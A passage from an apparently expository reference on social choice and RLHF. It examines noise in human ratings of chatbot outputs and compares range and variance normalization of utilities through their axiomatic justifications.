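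It's also unclear how far the score measures a lasting trait. Nitsch (2022) found that measurements of individual rationality have low reliability, a result that held in eight datasets totaling more than 1,600 participants. Random measurement error usually weakens correlations, so consistency may be more closely related to age or income than the Dutch figures suggest. But one test is a poor basis for deciding how erratic a particular person is. Different tests don't agree well either. Among 624 members of the Dutch panel who had also taken part in an earlier risk experiment, the consistency score correlated at only 0.178 with an estimate of how rarely they chose at random.

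### Noise in judgements of AI outputs

The budget score doesn't estimate β, and someone can score perfectly without making sensible choices. A person who puts every point in the same account, whatever the exchange rate, never contradicts themselves. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants did almost exactly this.

Comparing two chatbot answers is also a different task from dividing money. Raters must decide what makes an answer good, and they may be happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects where local background might matter. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted the same answer, and this was true of two or more answers, so at least one person must have accepted more than one. If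 raters had been forced to pick one answer, some might have chosen almost at random between two they liked, and in a Bradley–Terry fit this would look the same as carelessness.

More direct evidence of noise comes from people who judge the same content more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, the researchers selected three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points.

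Some of that difference comes from the prompts' wording rather than individual noise. In one pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but the average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Because the wording pushed raters in the same direction, averaging over more of them would not remove the effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This analysis used only PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. To measure inconsistency, the researchers took each rater's ratings within a theme, if there were at least five, and divided their variance by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's ratings drawn at random. They then split the raters at the median of this ratio.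 The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

The correlation between consistency and what people want may arise partly because the filter penalizes people who draw distinctions within a theme. It doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. For example, suppose two of five prompts about self-injury ask for methods and three ask which dangers to avoid. A rater who gives all five a 90 looks perfectly consistent. One who gives the first two 90 and the other three 10 looks inconsistent and more permissive, even if she would give the same ratings next week. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to draw such distinctions in their test of wording, including between two prompts about self-injury.

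The average ratings of the two halves differ by more than 13 points, which the abstract describes as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves supply equal numbers of ratings, removing one of them moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. To count reversed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt and classed the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with sampling from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when they used only the more consistent half and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The paper does not explain which of these reversals are included in the 18.6 per cent. Dropping half the raters at random could also reverse verdicts on prompts near the threshold, and this analysis does not show how many.

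Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. Whether inconsistent answers should count at all is a separate question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 raters. If the same is true of actual repeat answers, giving more weight to particular demographic groups would not restore the influence that erratic raters lose. To measure consistency directly, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 per cent of their items again, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

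## How does range normalization work, and what justifies it?

Range normalization takes consistency out of a person's scale without anyone having to measure it, because β cancels from the normalized value of every option x:

(βu(x) − βu_min) / (βu_max − βu_min) = (u(x) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min),

where u_min and u_max are the person's true utilities for their worst and best options. Any constant that the fitting procedure added to all the utilities disappears in the subtractions.

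The cancellation is exact only if the analyst knows the fitted utilities exactly. Estimates from a limited number of choices also contain errors, which are not multiples of β and so do not cancel.

The person must also have the same β in every comparison. Suppose Ben finds B and C hard to tell apart, so that his β is 1 in comparisons with A but only 0.25 between B and C. No set of utilities then fits all his choices. The closest Bradley–Terry fit, calculated for this reference with equal numbers of answers on each pair, puts C 79 per cent of the way from A to B instead of the true 60 per cent. Normalization cannot correct this error because it sets only the two ends of Ben's scale.

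Finally, β must be positive, which excludes people who choose at random (β = 0). If β is negative, perhaps because someone misread the instructions and keeps choosing the option they like less, their best and worst options swap and each normalized value r(x) becomes 1 − r(x).

None of this justifies choosing the range over other measures of spread. Dividing by the standard deviation would also remove β, but it would give people different relative weights than dividing by the range does. An analyst who chooses the range needs a reason to treat the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. Relative utilitarianism is the ethical view that we should do so, and economists have defended it on grounds unrelated to noisy choices.

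### Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

The defence starts from Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state in a precise form. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles that give each option some probability, and it has these conditions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do society's. As *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* explains, this means among other things that people can compare any two goods and value none infinitely more than another.
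- If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers it too. This is the Strong Pareto condition.
- For each person, there is a pair of lotteries that matters to that person and to nobody else. Economists call this condition Independent Prospects.

Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

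w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p),

with every weight above zero. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They also have no meaning apart from the utility functions, since doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

Harsanyi's axioms therefore permit the unequal weights that normalization is supposed to prevent. Adding fitted utilities weights each person by β. As long as every β is positive, the resulting ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and expected utility theory, even if Ada counts four times as much as Ben. The weights can also depend on what people want. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a social planner could give someone almost no weight for having "bad taste", or extra weight for having unusual preferences that need protection, without violating the axioms.

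### Weakening Arrow's axioms

To set the weights, Dhillon and Mertens started from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no method of combining preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. The impossibility remains even if everyone has expected utility preferences.

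Arrow's condition prevents society from considering how strongly people feel. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example with two people and three options. One person's utilities for f, g and h are 1, 0 and α, and the other's are 0, 1 and α. It seems reasonable for society to put h last if α is close to 0 and first if it is close to 1. Arrow's condition forbids this, because each person ranks the options in the same order for every α between 0 and 1.

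Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell a more vivid example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Someone allowed to look only at the children's rankings of x and y sees a four-to-one majority for x. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls Arrow's decision to impose the condition on ethical questions "an unfortunate idea".

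Dhillon and Mertens replaced Arrow's condition with a weaker one about redundant options. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone considers exactly as good. Society's ranking of the other options must not depend on what people think of the redundant ones. This allows the ranking to reflect strength of preference, which Arrow's condition excludes.

Brandl lists the seven axioms in Dhillon and Mertens's system and, while proving a related theorem, describes rules that break particular axioms. The table states each axiom in plain words and gives a rule it excludes.

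| Axiom | What it requires | Example of an excluded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | If nobody prefers any option to another, neither does society | Adding the preferences of an imaginary extra person |
| Non-triviality | Society is not always indifferent | Ignoring everybody |
| No ill will | Society does not reverse the wishes of the only person who cares | Giving people negative weights |
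| Monotonicity | If society is indifferent between two lotteries and a person with no preferences comes to favour one, society does not then favour the other | Weights that depend on everybody's preferences at once |
| Independence of redundant alternatives | Views about redundant options do not affect the ranking of the others | More weight for people whose preferences resemble an approved set |
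| Continuity | Small changes in people's preferences do not cause sudden changes in society's | Extra weight for people who share exactly the same preferences |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's preferences does not change the result | Double weight for one named person |

Only relative utilitarianism satisfies all seven.

### How the weights become equal

Börgers and Choo give a proof that uses similar axioms and is easier to follow. They describe weights in terms of trade-offs between probabilities. Suppose a planner can shift some probability from Ada's worst outcome to her best, but only by shifting some from Ben's best outcome to his worst. The planner's marginal rate of substitution is the number of percentage points Ben can lose for each one Ada gains before the planner objects. If Ada and Ben were the only people in the group, an analyst who added their fitted utilities would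 accept a four-point loss for Ben in return for a one-point gain for Ada. Under relative utilitarianism, the rate is always one for one.

The proof has four steps:

1. Strong Pareto, as in Harsanyi's theorem, makes society's utility a weighted sum. The proof writes each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weights are still unknown.
2. A separability axiom makes the trade-off between two people depend only on the preferences of those two. It follows that each person's weight can depend only on their own preferences. This excludes extra weight for being in a minority.
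3. An invariance axiom, closely related to the one about redundant options, makes each person's weight constant. Suppose Ben moves C from 60 to 90 per cent of the way from A, his worst option, to B, his best. Suppose also that everyone else is indifferent between these three, though they care about other options. C is redundant both before and after the change, so Ben's weight must stay the same. By step 2, it must also stay the same when the others do care about A, B and C. Changing one option at a time can turn any set of preferences into any other, so Ben's weight cannot depend on what he wants.
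4. Anonymity makes the constant weights equal.

The range becomes relevant at the third step. Moving C changes Ben's variance but not his range, because his worst and best options stay where they were. Over A, B and C alone, the move would raise the standard deviation of his utilities, which would reduce his weight under variance normalization by about 9 per cent, according to a calculation made for this reference. Anyone who accepts the axiom about redundant options must therefore reject variance normalization.

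The main dispute is therefore over the axiom. Dhillon and Mertens, as reported by Börgers and Choo, argue that changing people's views of redundant options does not change which combinations of expected utility are achievable. If only those combinations matter for welfare, the change should make no difference. Someone who thinks a person's influence should depend on all their utilities, not only the highest and lowest, has no reason to accept this.

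The theorems also have technical limits. Börgers and Choo assume that no two people have identical preferences, which excludes Ben and Cy, and they construct a suitable set of preferences only when there are more than six times as many options as people. They think a large number of options is reasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens, but a survey in which a thousand people compare ten options would not qualify. Brandl's theorem excludes groups in which everyone has either the same utility function or its exact opposite, but it needs only three people and four outcomes. The case for equal weights therefore probably does not depend on having so many options.

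An earlier derivation, published by Dhillon in 1998, has not held up. It was based on the idea that society could first combine the preferences of subgroups and then combine the results. *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, by Börgers and Choo (2017), restores a condition missing from one of its theorems, with Dhillon's agreement, and shows that the corrected theorem is false. Börgers and Choo do not know whether the main result can be repaired. The 1999 theorem uses different axioms, so this counterexample does not refute it. But Börgers and Choo also found a mistake in the 1999 paper, which claims that monotonicity alone makes a person's weight independent of other people's preferences. An example in the same paper disproves the claim, but the theorem also assumes continuity, which excludes that example.

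Which options set the range depends on the axioms. Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems that relax different Arrow restrictions. If society must ignore preferences about unavailable options, the range runs from the worst to the best option on the menu. If society must rank options the same way whatever else is on the menu, the range covers every possible option in the setting, including unavailable ones. Both methods are relative utilitarianism, but they choose differently in the kindergarten example. The menu there contains only x and y, so the menu range gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1. The wider range includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, and a toy is worth almost nothing compared with avoiding death. Option y, which saves the child, then wins by about 5 to 4.

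### Opposed preferences of equal strength

Karni and Weymark reach the same rule without asking what society would do if people's preferences changed. They keep Harsanyi's axioms and add one about two people who disagree.

They measure strength of preference by probability, using gambles between a person's worst and best options. Φ(p) is the chance of the best option that makes such a gamble exactly as good for the person as lottery p, and Φ is the person's range-normalized utility. The person's strength of preference for p over q is Φ(p) − Φ(q). Ben therefore prefers C to A with strength 0.6 and B to C with strength 0.4.

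The impartiality axiom applies when one person prefers p to q, another prefers q to p with equal strength, and everybody else is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's indifference between p and q means that

w₁(Φ₁(p) − Φ₁(q)) + w₂(Φ₂(p) − Φ₂(q)) = 0.

The two differences are equal in size and opposite in sign, so w₁ must equal w₂. Independent Prospects guarantees that a suitable pair of lotteries exists for any two people, so everyone has the same weight.

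The axiom is appealing, but the conclusion depends on how Karni and Weymark define strength. Their proof would also work with another scale for each person's utilities. If we measured strength in units of each person's standard deviation, the same axiom would lead to variance normalization. If we measured it by fitted utility, the axiom would lead to adding fitted utilities, and giving Ada four times Ben's weight would count as impartial.

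Karni and Weymark describe their measure as a normative judgement and offer three arguments for it, all of which they call "contentious". One is that probability is a natural measure of how much someone prefers an option. Another is that expected utilities are easy to calculate. The third is that if two people have equal and opposite claims about lotteries p and q, their claims remain equal when each lottery is replaced by a mixture of the two. The last two arguments support using utilities derived from gambles, but they would hold on any scale. To justify a scale from 0 to 1 for everyone, they appeal to the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

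### What the theorems imply about noisy choices

All these results start from exact preferences over lotteries. Börgers and Choo assume that an observer has seen enough choices to infer them. The theorems do not account for how consistently people choose, so two people with the same preferences must have the same influence, even if one chooses erratically.

This gives some support to normalization as a remedy. Suppose Ada and Ben exchanged preferences but kept their own levels of consistency. Anonymity requires society to rank the options as it did before. But with fitted utilities, the totals for A and B would change from 4 and 2 to 1 and 5, so the winner would change from A to B. If β has no bearing on what a person is owed, anonymity is a good reason to remove β.

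A defender of consistency weights could reply that the exchange should include β as well as preferences. Adding up fitted utilities would pass that test, because it treats people with the same preferences and the same β alike. The theorems rule out this reply because they assume that only preferences matter.

An ethical theory from 1881 supports something close to consistency weights. Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference in pleasure a person can notice as the unit of utility for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* derives a modern version, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, we could define that difference as the utility gap at which a person picks the better option 75 per cent of the time, which is ln 3/β, or about 0.27 for Ada and 1.10 for Ben. Its inverse is proportional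 to β, so weighting true utilities by it gives the same ranking as adding fitted utilities. The paper describes Edgeworth's weights as "one person one vote", which shows how little people agree on what equal treatment means. But if Ben's choices are erratic because he is tired, his threshold measures his tiredness rather than the strength of his claim.

Applying the theorems to fitted utilities also requires assuming that two ways of measuring utility agree, which they may not. The theorems measure utility by gambles, whereas the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how often people pick one option over another. For example, Ben might consider C exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of B and a 40 per cent chance of A, while his choice frequencies place C 80 per cent of the way from A to B. Range normalization would set A to 0 and B to 1 in both cases, but C would be 0.6 by the first method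 and 0.8 by the second. The axioms support only the first value. An analyst could check whether the methods agree by asking people about gambles as well as sure options, though erratic choosers would presumably answer those questions erratically too.

The theorems also concern equalizing the ranges of people's true preferences, so they do not show that estimated scales have equal effects. When a person's choices are few and erratic, part of the distance between their estimated best and worst options is error, and normalization includes that error in the 0-to-1 scale. Two people can then have the same estimated range even though one person's numbers contain much less information about what they want.

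### Equal ranges as a convention

The oldest objection is that nobody has discovered that people's ranges of welfare are equal. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2021) finds that economists and philosophers have criticized the 0 to 1 scale almost as often as they have proposed it. Most critics say it wrongly assumes that the best and worst options mean the same to different people. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over one dollar. If those gambles are the only options, range normalization treats winning the dollar as equally important to both.

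Sen and Weymark had raised a related objection to Harsanyi's own interpretation of his theorem. The axioms of expected utility describe how a person ranks lotteries, but they do not show that the numbers representing this ranking also measure the person's well-being. A person's caution about gambles, for example, could affect the numbers without changing how much they enjoy each option. The sum of these utilities therefore need not be a sum of welfare, even before rescaling.

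Defenders of relative utilitarianism usually reply that equal ranges are a requirement of fairness rather than a fact about welfare. On this view, which Fleurbaey and Zuber attribute to John Isbell and Uzi Segal, society should treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, whatever people feel. Karni and Weymark accept that their rule would not generally maximize total well-being even if well-being could be measured objectively. They think this may be an advantage, because maximizing that total would favour people with a greater capacity for well-being.

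This is a good answer to the charge that normalization rests on a false belief, but it means that relative utilitarians cannot describe the sum of normalized utilities as an estimate of total welfare. It also does not deal with Luce and Raiffa's example, where the two people may have the same capacity for well-being and the poor person needs the dollar more. The appeal to fairness is most convincing when the options cover much of what matters in each person's life, and much weaker when the choice is trivial for some people and serious for others.

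Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a different convention for decisions about money. They scale utilities so that a small increase in consumption is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. Moving a small amount from anyone above the line to anyone below it then always increases total utility, provided people are averse to risk. Range normalization doesn't guarantee this, and it can't be applied if there is no limit to how well off a person could be. Fleurbaey and Zuber's method would also cancel β, because β multiplies the slope of a person's fitted utility as well as its level. But it needs a good that everybody wants more of, such as consumption, so it would not help an analyst compare people's preferences between chatbot answers.

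## How does variance normalization work, and does it give everyone an equal say?

Variance normalization measures a person's scale by how widely their utilities spread over all the options, whereas range normalization uses only the best and the worst. Defenders of variance normalization say that it gives everyone an "equal say". Whether it does depends on how influence is defined, since different definitions lead to different schemes. The worked examples below were calculated for this reference unless a source is given.

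### The formula and the weights on options

Let p(x) be the weight on option x, with the weights adding up to 1. A person's mean utility m and standard deviation s are

m = Σ p(x)u(x) and s = √(Σ p(x)(u(x) − m)²),

and the normalized utility of x is

z(x) = (u(x) − m) / s.

Fitted utilities have the form βu(x) + c, where c is whatever constant the fitting procedure added. Their mean is βm + c and their standard deviation is βs, so

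(βu(x) + c − βm − c) / (βs) = (u(x) − m) / s.

β therefore cancels, under the same conditions as for the range: the analyst must know the fitted utilities exactly, and the person must have a single, positive β.

Subtracting the mean m cannot change the ranking, but it can affect which options are chosen if the group picks several and drops any with a negative total. For this reason, *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024), which combines several groups' scores for projects, also considers dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. This discards fewer projects.

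*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a closely related formula. It models a stakeholder's utility as a weighted sum of an outcome's features, rescales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and then averages the weights across people. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally across outcomes, this is the same as variance normalization. If they vary unequally, someone who cares only about a feature that hardly varies will have little influence.

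The weights p(x) need their own justification. Suppose a person gives one option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. If the valued option has a weight of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3. Raising the weight to 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 0.5, which makes the person's normalized preference for that option 40 per cent smaller. Listing the option several times has the same effect as raising its weight, so duplicates can change the result.

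*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes weighting options by a prior probability, fixed before any evidence arrives, and calculating the variance over every possible decision. One reason not to use only the current menu is that, with two options, every scheme of this kind amounts to a majority vote, and majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose four people give A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 2, three people give them 2, 0 and 1, and another three give them 1, 2 and 0. In separate contests, B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. Normalizing once over all three options avoids this cycle and puts C first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also want to allow for decisions that matter more to one person than to another, which is impossible if everyone's utilities are given the same spread on every menu.

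They admit that their version is harder to use, since it requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Everyone must also use the same weights, although their prior probabilities may differ. They reply that anyone who adds up preferences already has to settle disagreements about probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) note in *Moral Uncertainty* that one advantage of using weights is that the variance can be finite even when utility has no upper or lower limit and its range is therefore infinite.

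### The case against the other schemes

Sen criticized range normalization in 1970, arguing that other rules were just as symmetrical. One of his examples amounts to equalizing the distance between each person's mean utility and the utility of their worst option. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who also thought the range arbitrary, asked why not equalize the distance between the mean and the best option instead.

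Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because they treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person gives a single option 1 and nine others 0, while another gives a single option 0 and nine others 1. The distance from the mean to the best option is 0.9 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Equalizing this distance would multiply the second person's utilities by nine relative to the first's, even though each person only sets one option apart from the rest. Sen's example would favour the first person by the same factor. Equalizing range or variance would scale both people's utilities by the same amount.

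Their complaint about the range is that it ignores everything between the ends. Imagine that one person gives five options 1 and five options 0. Another gives one option 1, one option 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but the average gap between two different options is 0.56 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, so the first has far more effect on most decisions. After variance normalization, the average gaps are 1.11 and 0.89. (The paper's own example concerns moral theories, where range normalization lets a theory that absolutely forbids lying prevail on 1 per cent confidence.)

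Two other measures of spread pass these tests as well as variance: the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap in utility between two options, and the average distance of the options from the person's median utility. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it unclear which of the three gives the best results. To choose between them, the paper uses two formal definitions of equal say. It develops these mainly for moral theories, but MacAskill and colleagues trace the underlying results to an earlier manuscript by Cotton-Barratt on adding up preferences. The idea of equal say arguably suits people better than theories, since a theory can't be treated unfairly.

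### Equal distance from having no preference

Under the first definition, people have an equal say if their utilities are equally far from a flat function, which gives every option the same utility and so has no effect on the group's ranking. Each person receives the same amount of credit to spend on moving their utilities away from this function.

With n options, we can treat a utility function as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. The flat functions form a line, on which all the coordinates are equal. The nearest point on that line has every coordinate equal to the person's mean, m. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance to it is

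√(Σ (u(x) − m)²) = s√n,

if the options have equal weights. The paper leaves out the factor √n, which makes no difference because it is the same for everyone. Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations.

But this result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is the sum of the changes in each coordinate, the nearest flat function lies at the person's median utility, and equal say means an equal average distance from the median. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the nearest flat function lies halfway between the best and worst utilities. That distance is half the range, so the same argument then supports range normalization.

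Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it is "not obviously correct". The choice of distance measure determines whether a person who moves five options slightly counts as using as much influence as one who moves a single option a lot, and it is hard to make on mathematical grounds alone.

### Preferences as points on a sphere

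We can draw each person's utilities, with the mean subtracted, as an arrow from the origin. The arrow's direction shows what the person wants, and β affects only its length. With the fitted utilities from the earlier example, Ada's arrow is 3.27 units long and Ben's is 0.71. Variance normalization removes the effect of β by making both arrows the same length without changing their directions, so their tips lie on a circle. With four options, the tips would lie on a sphere.

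The cosine of the angle between two people's arrows is the correlation between their utilities, which is −0.92 for Ada and Ben. Variance normalization makes the arrows equally long, so their sum points in the direction with the highest average correlation with everyone's utilities. That direction represents the scoring of the options that fits people best on average, if we measure fit by correlation and count each person once.

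In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) give a mathematical reason for representing preferences as points on a sphere. They look for a smooth measure of distance between preferences that meets two conditions. First, relabelling the options must not change any distance. Second, if Betty gradually brings Alice round to her view by the shortest route, anything they agreed on at the start must still be agreed at every step. With four or more options, only distance along the surface of a sphere meets both conditions, apart from a change of units. With three options, distance along six edges of a cube, where range normalization places people's preferences, also works.

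Durand and colleagues warn against reading this theorem as a proof that variance normalization is the natural way to compare people. In their example, moving from one candidate to another raises one person's utility by 0.71 and lowers another's by 0.35. They say these numbers cannot be compared, even though both people's utilities are on the sphere. The theorem concerns how different two people's preferences are, which depends on the directions of their arrows, so it would still hold if we multiplied Ada's arrow by four. Giving everyone an arrow of length 1 is a separate decision about how much each person should count.

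### Equal voting power

The second definition of equal say comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the result, assuming all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend this idea to people whose votes express strength of preference.

Suppose everyone else's total puts b ahead of a by an uncertain amount D. A newcomer, whose utilities count with a small weight ε, prefers a by g units. The newcomer changes the result if D lies between 0 and εg. If f is the probability density of D at zero, the chance of this is about

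f × ε × g.

If one person's utility gap between two options is twice another's, that person is twice as likely to be decisive between them. Averaged over all pairs of options, people are equally likely to be decisive if their utilities have the same mean absolute difference.

However, getting one's way matters more in some decisions than in others. Each time the newcomer changes the result from b to a, they gain g, so their expected gain is about

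f × ε × g².

The average of g² over pairs is twice the variance, so equal variances give people equal expected gains. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is the more natural way to measure voting power. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best measure because it is the only one supported by both definitions of equal say.

The proof assumes that nobody knows in advance which options other people favour. Otherwise f would differ between pairs, and someone who cared mostly about the two front-runners would have more power than their variance suggests. In the proof, the weights on options come from each option's chance of being available. Strictly, the proof needs these chances to be equal, because it treats whether an option appears as unrelated to how many options appear.

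A more serious difficulty is that the argument measures each person's gain in their own normalized units. Consistency requires this, since the paper has no other scale for comparing people. But if we did know how much people cared, equal expected gains would look much less fair. To equalize gains on that scale, we would have to divide each person's utilities by their variance instead of their standard deviation, and someone who cared twice as much would have half the influence. Equal expected gains therefore look attractive partly because the normalized scale has already made everyone's stakes the same size.

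Similar reasoning led Samuel Merrill to propose variance normalization as a voting system in 1988, in a passage reproduced in Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System*. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100, and the count normalizes each voter's ratings by variance before adding them. Merrill considers a voter with utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0 for four candidates. If the count only added the ratings, the voter would do better to exaggerate them to 100, 100, 0 and 0, which raises a measure of expected benefit from 3,533 to 4,000. Under variance normalization, the honest ratings score 97.1 and the exaggerated ones 80.

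Voters do best by rating honestly because exaggeration also increases the standard deviation by which their ratings are divided. A voter's expected benefit is proportional to the correlation between their ratings and their true utilities, so reporting those utilities maximizes it. This result, like equal voting power, assumes that all close contests are equally likely. Merrill notes that when they aren't, the best ratings may differ from the voter's utilities.

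### A person who wants one thing and a person who wants five

The schemes' results differ most clearly when one person's preferences are much more concentrated than another's. Suppose there are ten equally weighted options. P gives option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. Q gives 1 to five options, including B but not A, and 0 to the rest.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.1 | 0.5 |
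| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gap between valued and other options, range normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Gap between valued and other options, variance normalization | 3.33 | 2 |
| Pairs of options the person cares about | 9 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Under range normalization, A ties with B and the other four options that Q values. Under variance normalization, A scores 2 in total and B scores 0.67, so A wins.

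P's advantage makes some sense if the group will face many decisions. If each decision is between two of the ten options, chosen at random, P has a stake in a fifth of the decisions and Q in more than half. P's larger gaps compensate for caring less often. Accurate Democracy compares the effect to vote trading, in which voters gain power over the issues they care about most by giving up power over others.

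Even then, P and Q may not be equally successful. Suppose they are the whole group, and it chooses once between each of the 45 pairs. With variance normalization, P gets his way in all nine choices that matter to him, and Q in 20 of the 25 that matter to her. With range normalization and a coin toss for ties, P would get his way in 72 per cent of his choices on average, and Q in 90 per cent of hers. The equal-say theorem concerns a small addition to a large and unpredictable group, so it does not apply to two people in direct conflict.

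P's advantage is much harder to defend when the only choice is between A and B. Q wants B over A, and her other four favourites don't help her if they aren't available. If normalized utilities are supposed to show how much people care, they imply that P cares 1.67 times as much as Q, and there is no evidence for that. An axiom of the kind that supports range normalization, such as Peitler and Schlag's rule about dropping comparable options from the menu, would require the tie to stand. On this view, P gets extra weight for being indifferent between options that nobody is proposing.

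Nor does the bonus simply reward people for wanting few things. Someone who values k of n options equally has a normalized gap of

n / √(k(n − k)).

For ten options, the gap falls from 3.33 when k = 1 to 2 when k = 5, then rises back to 3.33 when k = 9. A person who would accept all but one option gets the same gap as P. *Size approval voting* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2009) studies a family of rules that might suit those who think P deserves more weight. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the weight of each approval falls or stays the same as the voter approves more. Variance normalization does not belong to this family, because its gap grows again once a voter approves more than half of the options.

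### Which kind of influence is equal

The disagreement over P and Q comes from using "equal say" for several different things.

| What is equal between people | Scheme | P's gap divided by Q's |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect: the gap between best and worst options | Range | 1 |
| Average effect over options: typical distance from the mean, after squaring | Variance | 1.67 |
| Average effect over options: average distance from the median | Median distance | 5 |
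| Chance of being decisive in a large group | Mean absolute difference | 2.78 |
| Expected gain in a large group, in normalized units | Variance | 1.67 |

Under variance normalization, Q is still 1.67 times as likely as P to change the result, but P gains 1.67 times as much when he changes it. An analyst who wanted them to have equal chances of changing the result would have to favour P even more strongly. Someone who thinks variance normalization already favours P too much should therefore reject equal chances as well, and will probably prefer to normalize by the range.

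Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open why anyone should normalize people's utilities. As with equal ranges, one could defend equal variances as a fact about people or as a requirement of fairness. One could also deny that there is any fact about how people's utilities compare, and normalize them to reach an equitable agreement. The fairness and agreement defenses fit the idea of an equal say best, because neither treats P's larger gap as a fact about his feelings.

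None of these definitions of influence involves noise. The range, the standard deviation, the average distance from the median and the mean absolute difference all double when a person's utilities double, so dividing by any of them cancels β. The equal-say arguments can help an analyst choose between ways of removing β, but they take the utility functions as known. They would apply equally if Ada's fitted utilities were large because she cared four times as much as Ben.

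## Does normalization remove the effect of noise when utilities must be estimated from choices?

Normalization removes only part of the effect. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation undoes the shrinking of an erratic person's fitted utilities. But the analyst also learns less from noisy choices about what the person wants, and rescaling cannot add the missing information. This second problem did not arise in the earlier examples of normalization, where we assumed enough choices to measure fitted utilities exactly. With fewer choices, an erratic person's normalized utilities may consist mostly of error. Calculations below without a named source were made for this reference.

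### How much of an estimate is signal

Suppose a person compares every pair of m options n times. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) gives a general formula for the errors in the fitted utilities when their mean is set to zero. The formula assumes many comparisons, so it is only rough when there are few.

In this formula, the information from each answer again depends on the slope σ' of the logistic curve, which is at most 1/4. If we set every slope to 1/4, the information matrix has n(m − 1)/4 on its diagonal and −n/4 everywhere else. Applied to any set of utilities that add up to zero, this matrix simply multiplies them by nm/4. The error variance is the inverse of this, 4/(nm), reduced by a share 1/m because the mean is fixed. Each option's estimate therefore has an error variance of about

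e² = (4/(nm))(1 − 1/m).

The estimated utility of option x is βu(x) plus an error of this size. If the person's true utilities have variance v across the options, the signal has variance β²v and the estimates have variance β²v + e². Reliability is the share that is signal:

ρ = β²v / (β²v + e²).

Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation of the estimates, which includes the error. The signal that remains is

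βu(x) / √(β²v + e²) = √ρ × u(x)/√v.

With perfect knowledge, the person's normalized utility for x would be u(x)/√v. Their preferences therefore get only √ρ times the weight they should, and error makes up the rest of their normalized utilities.

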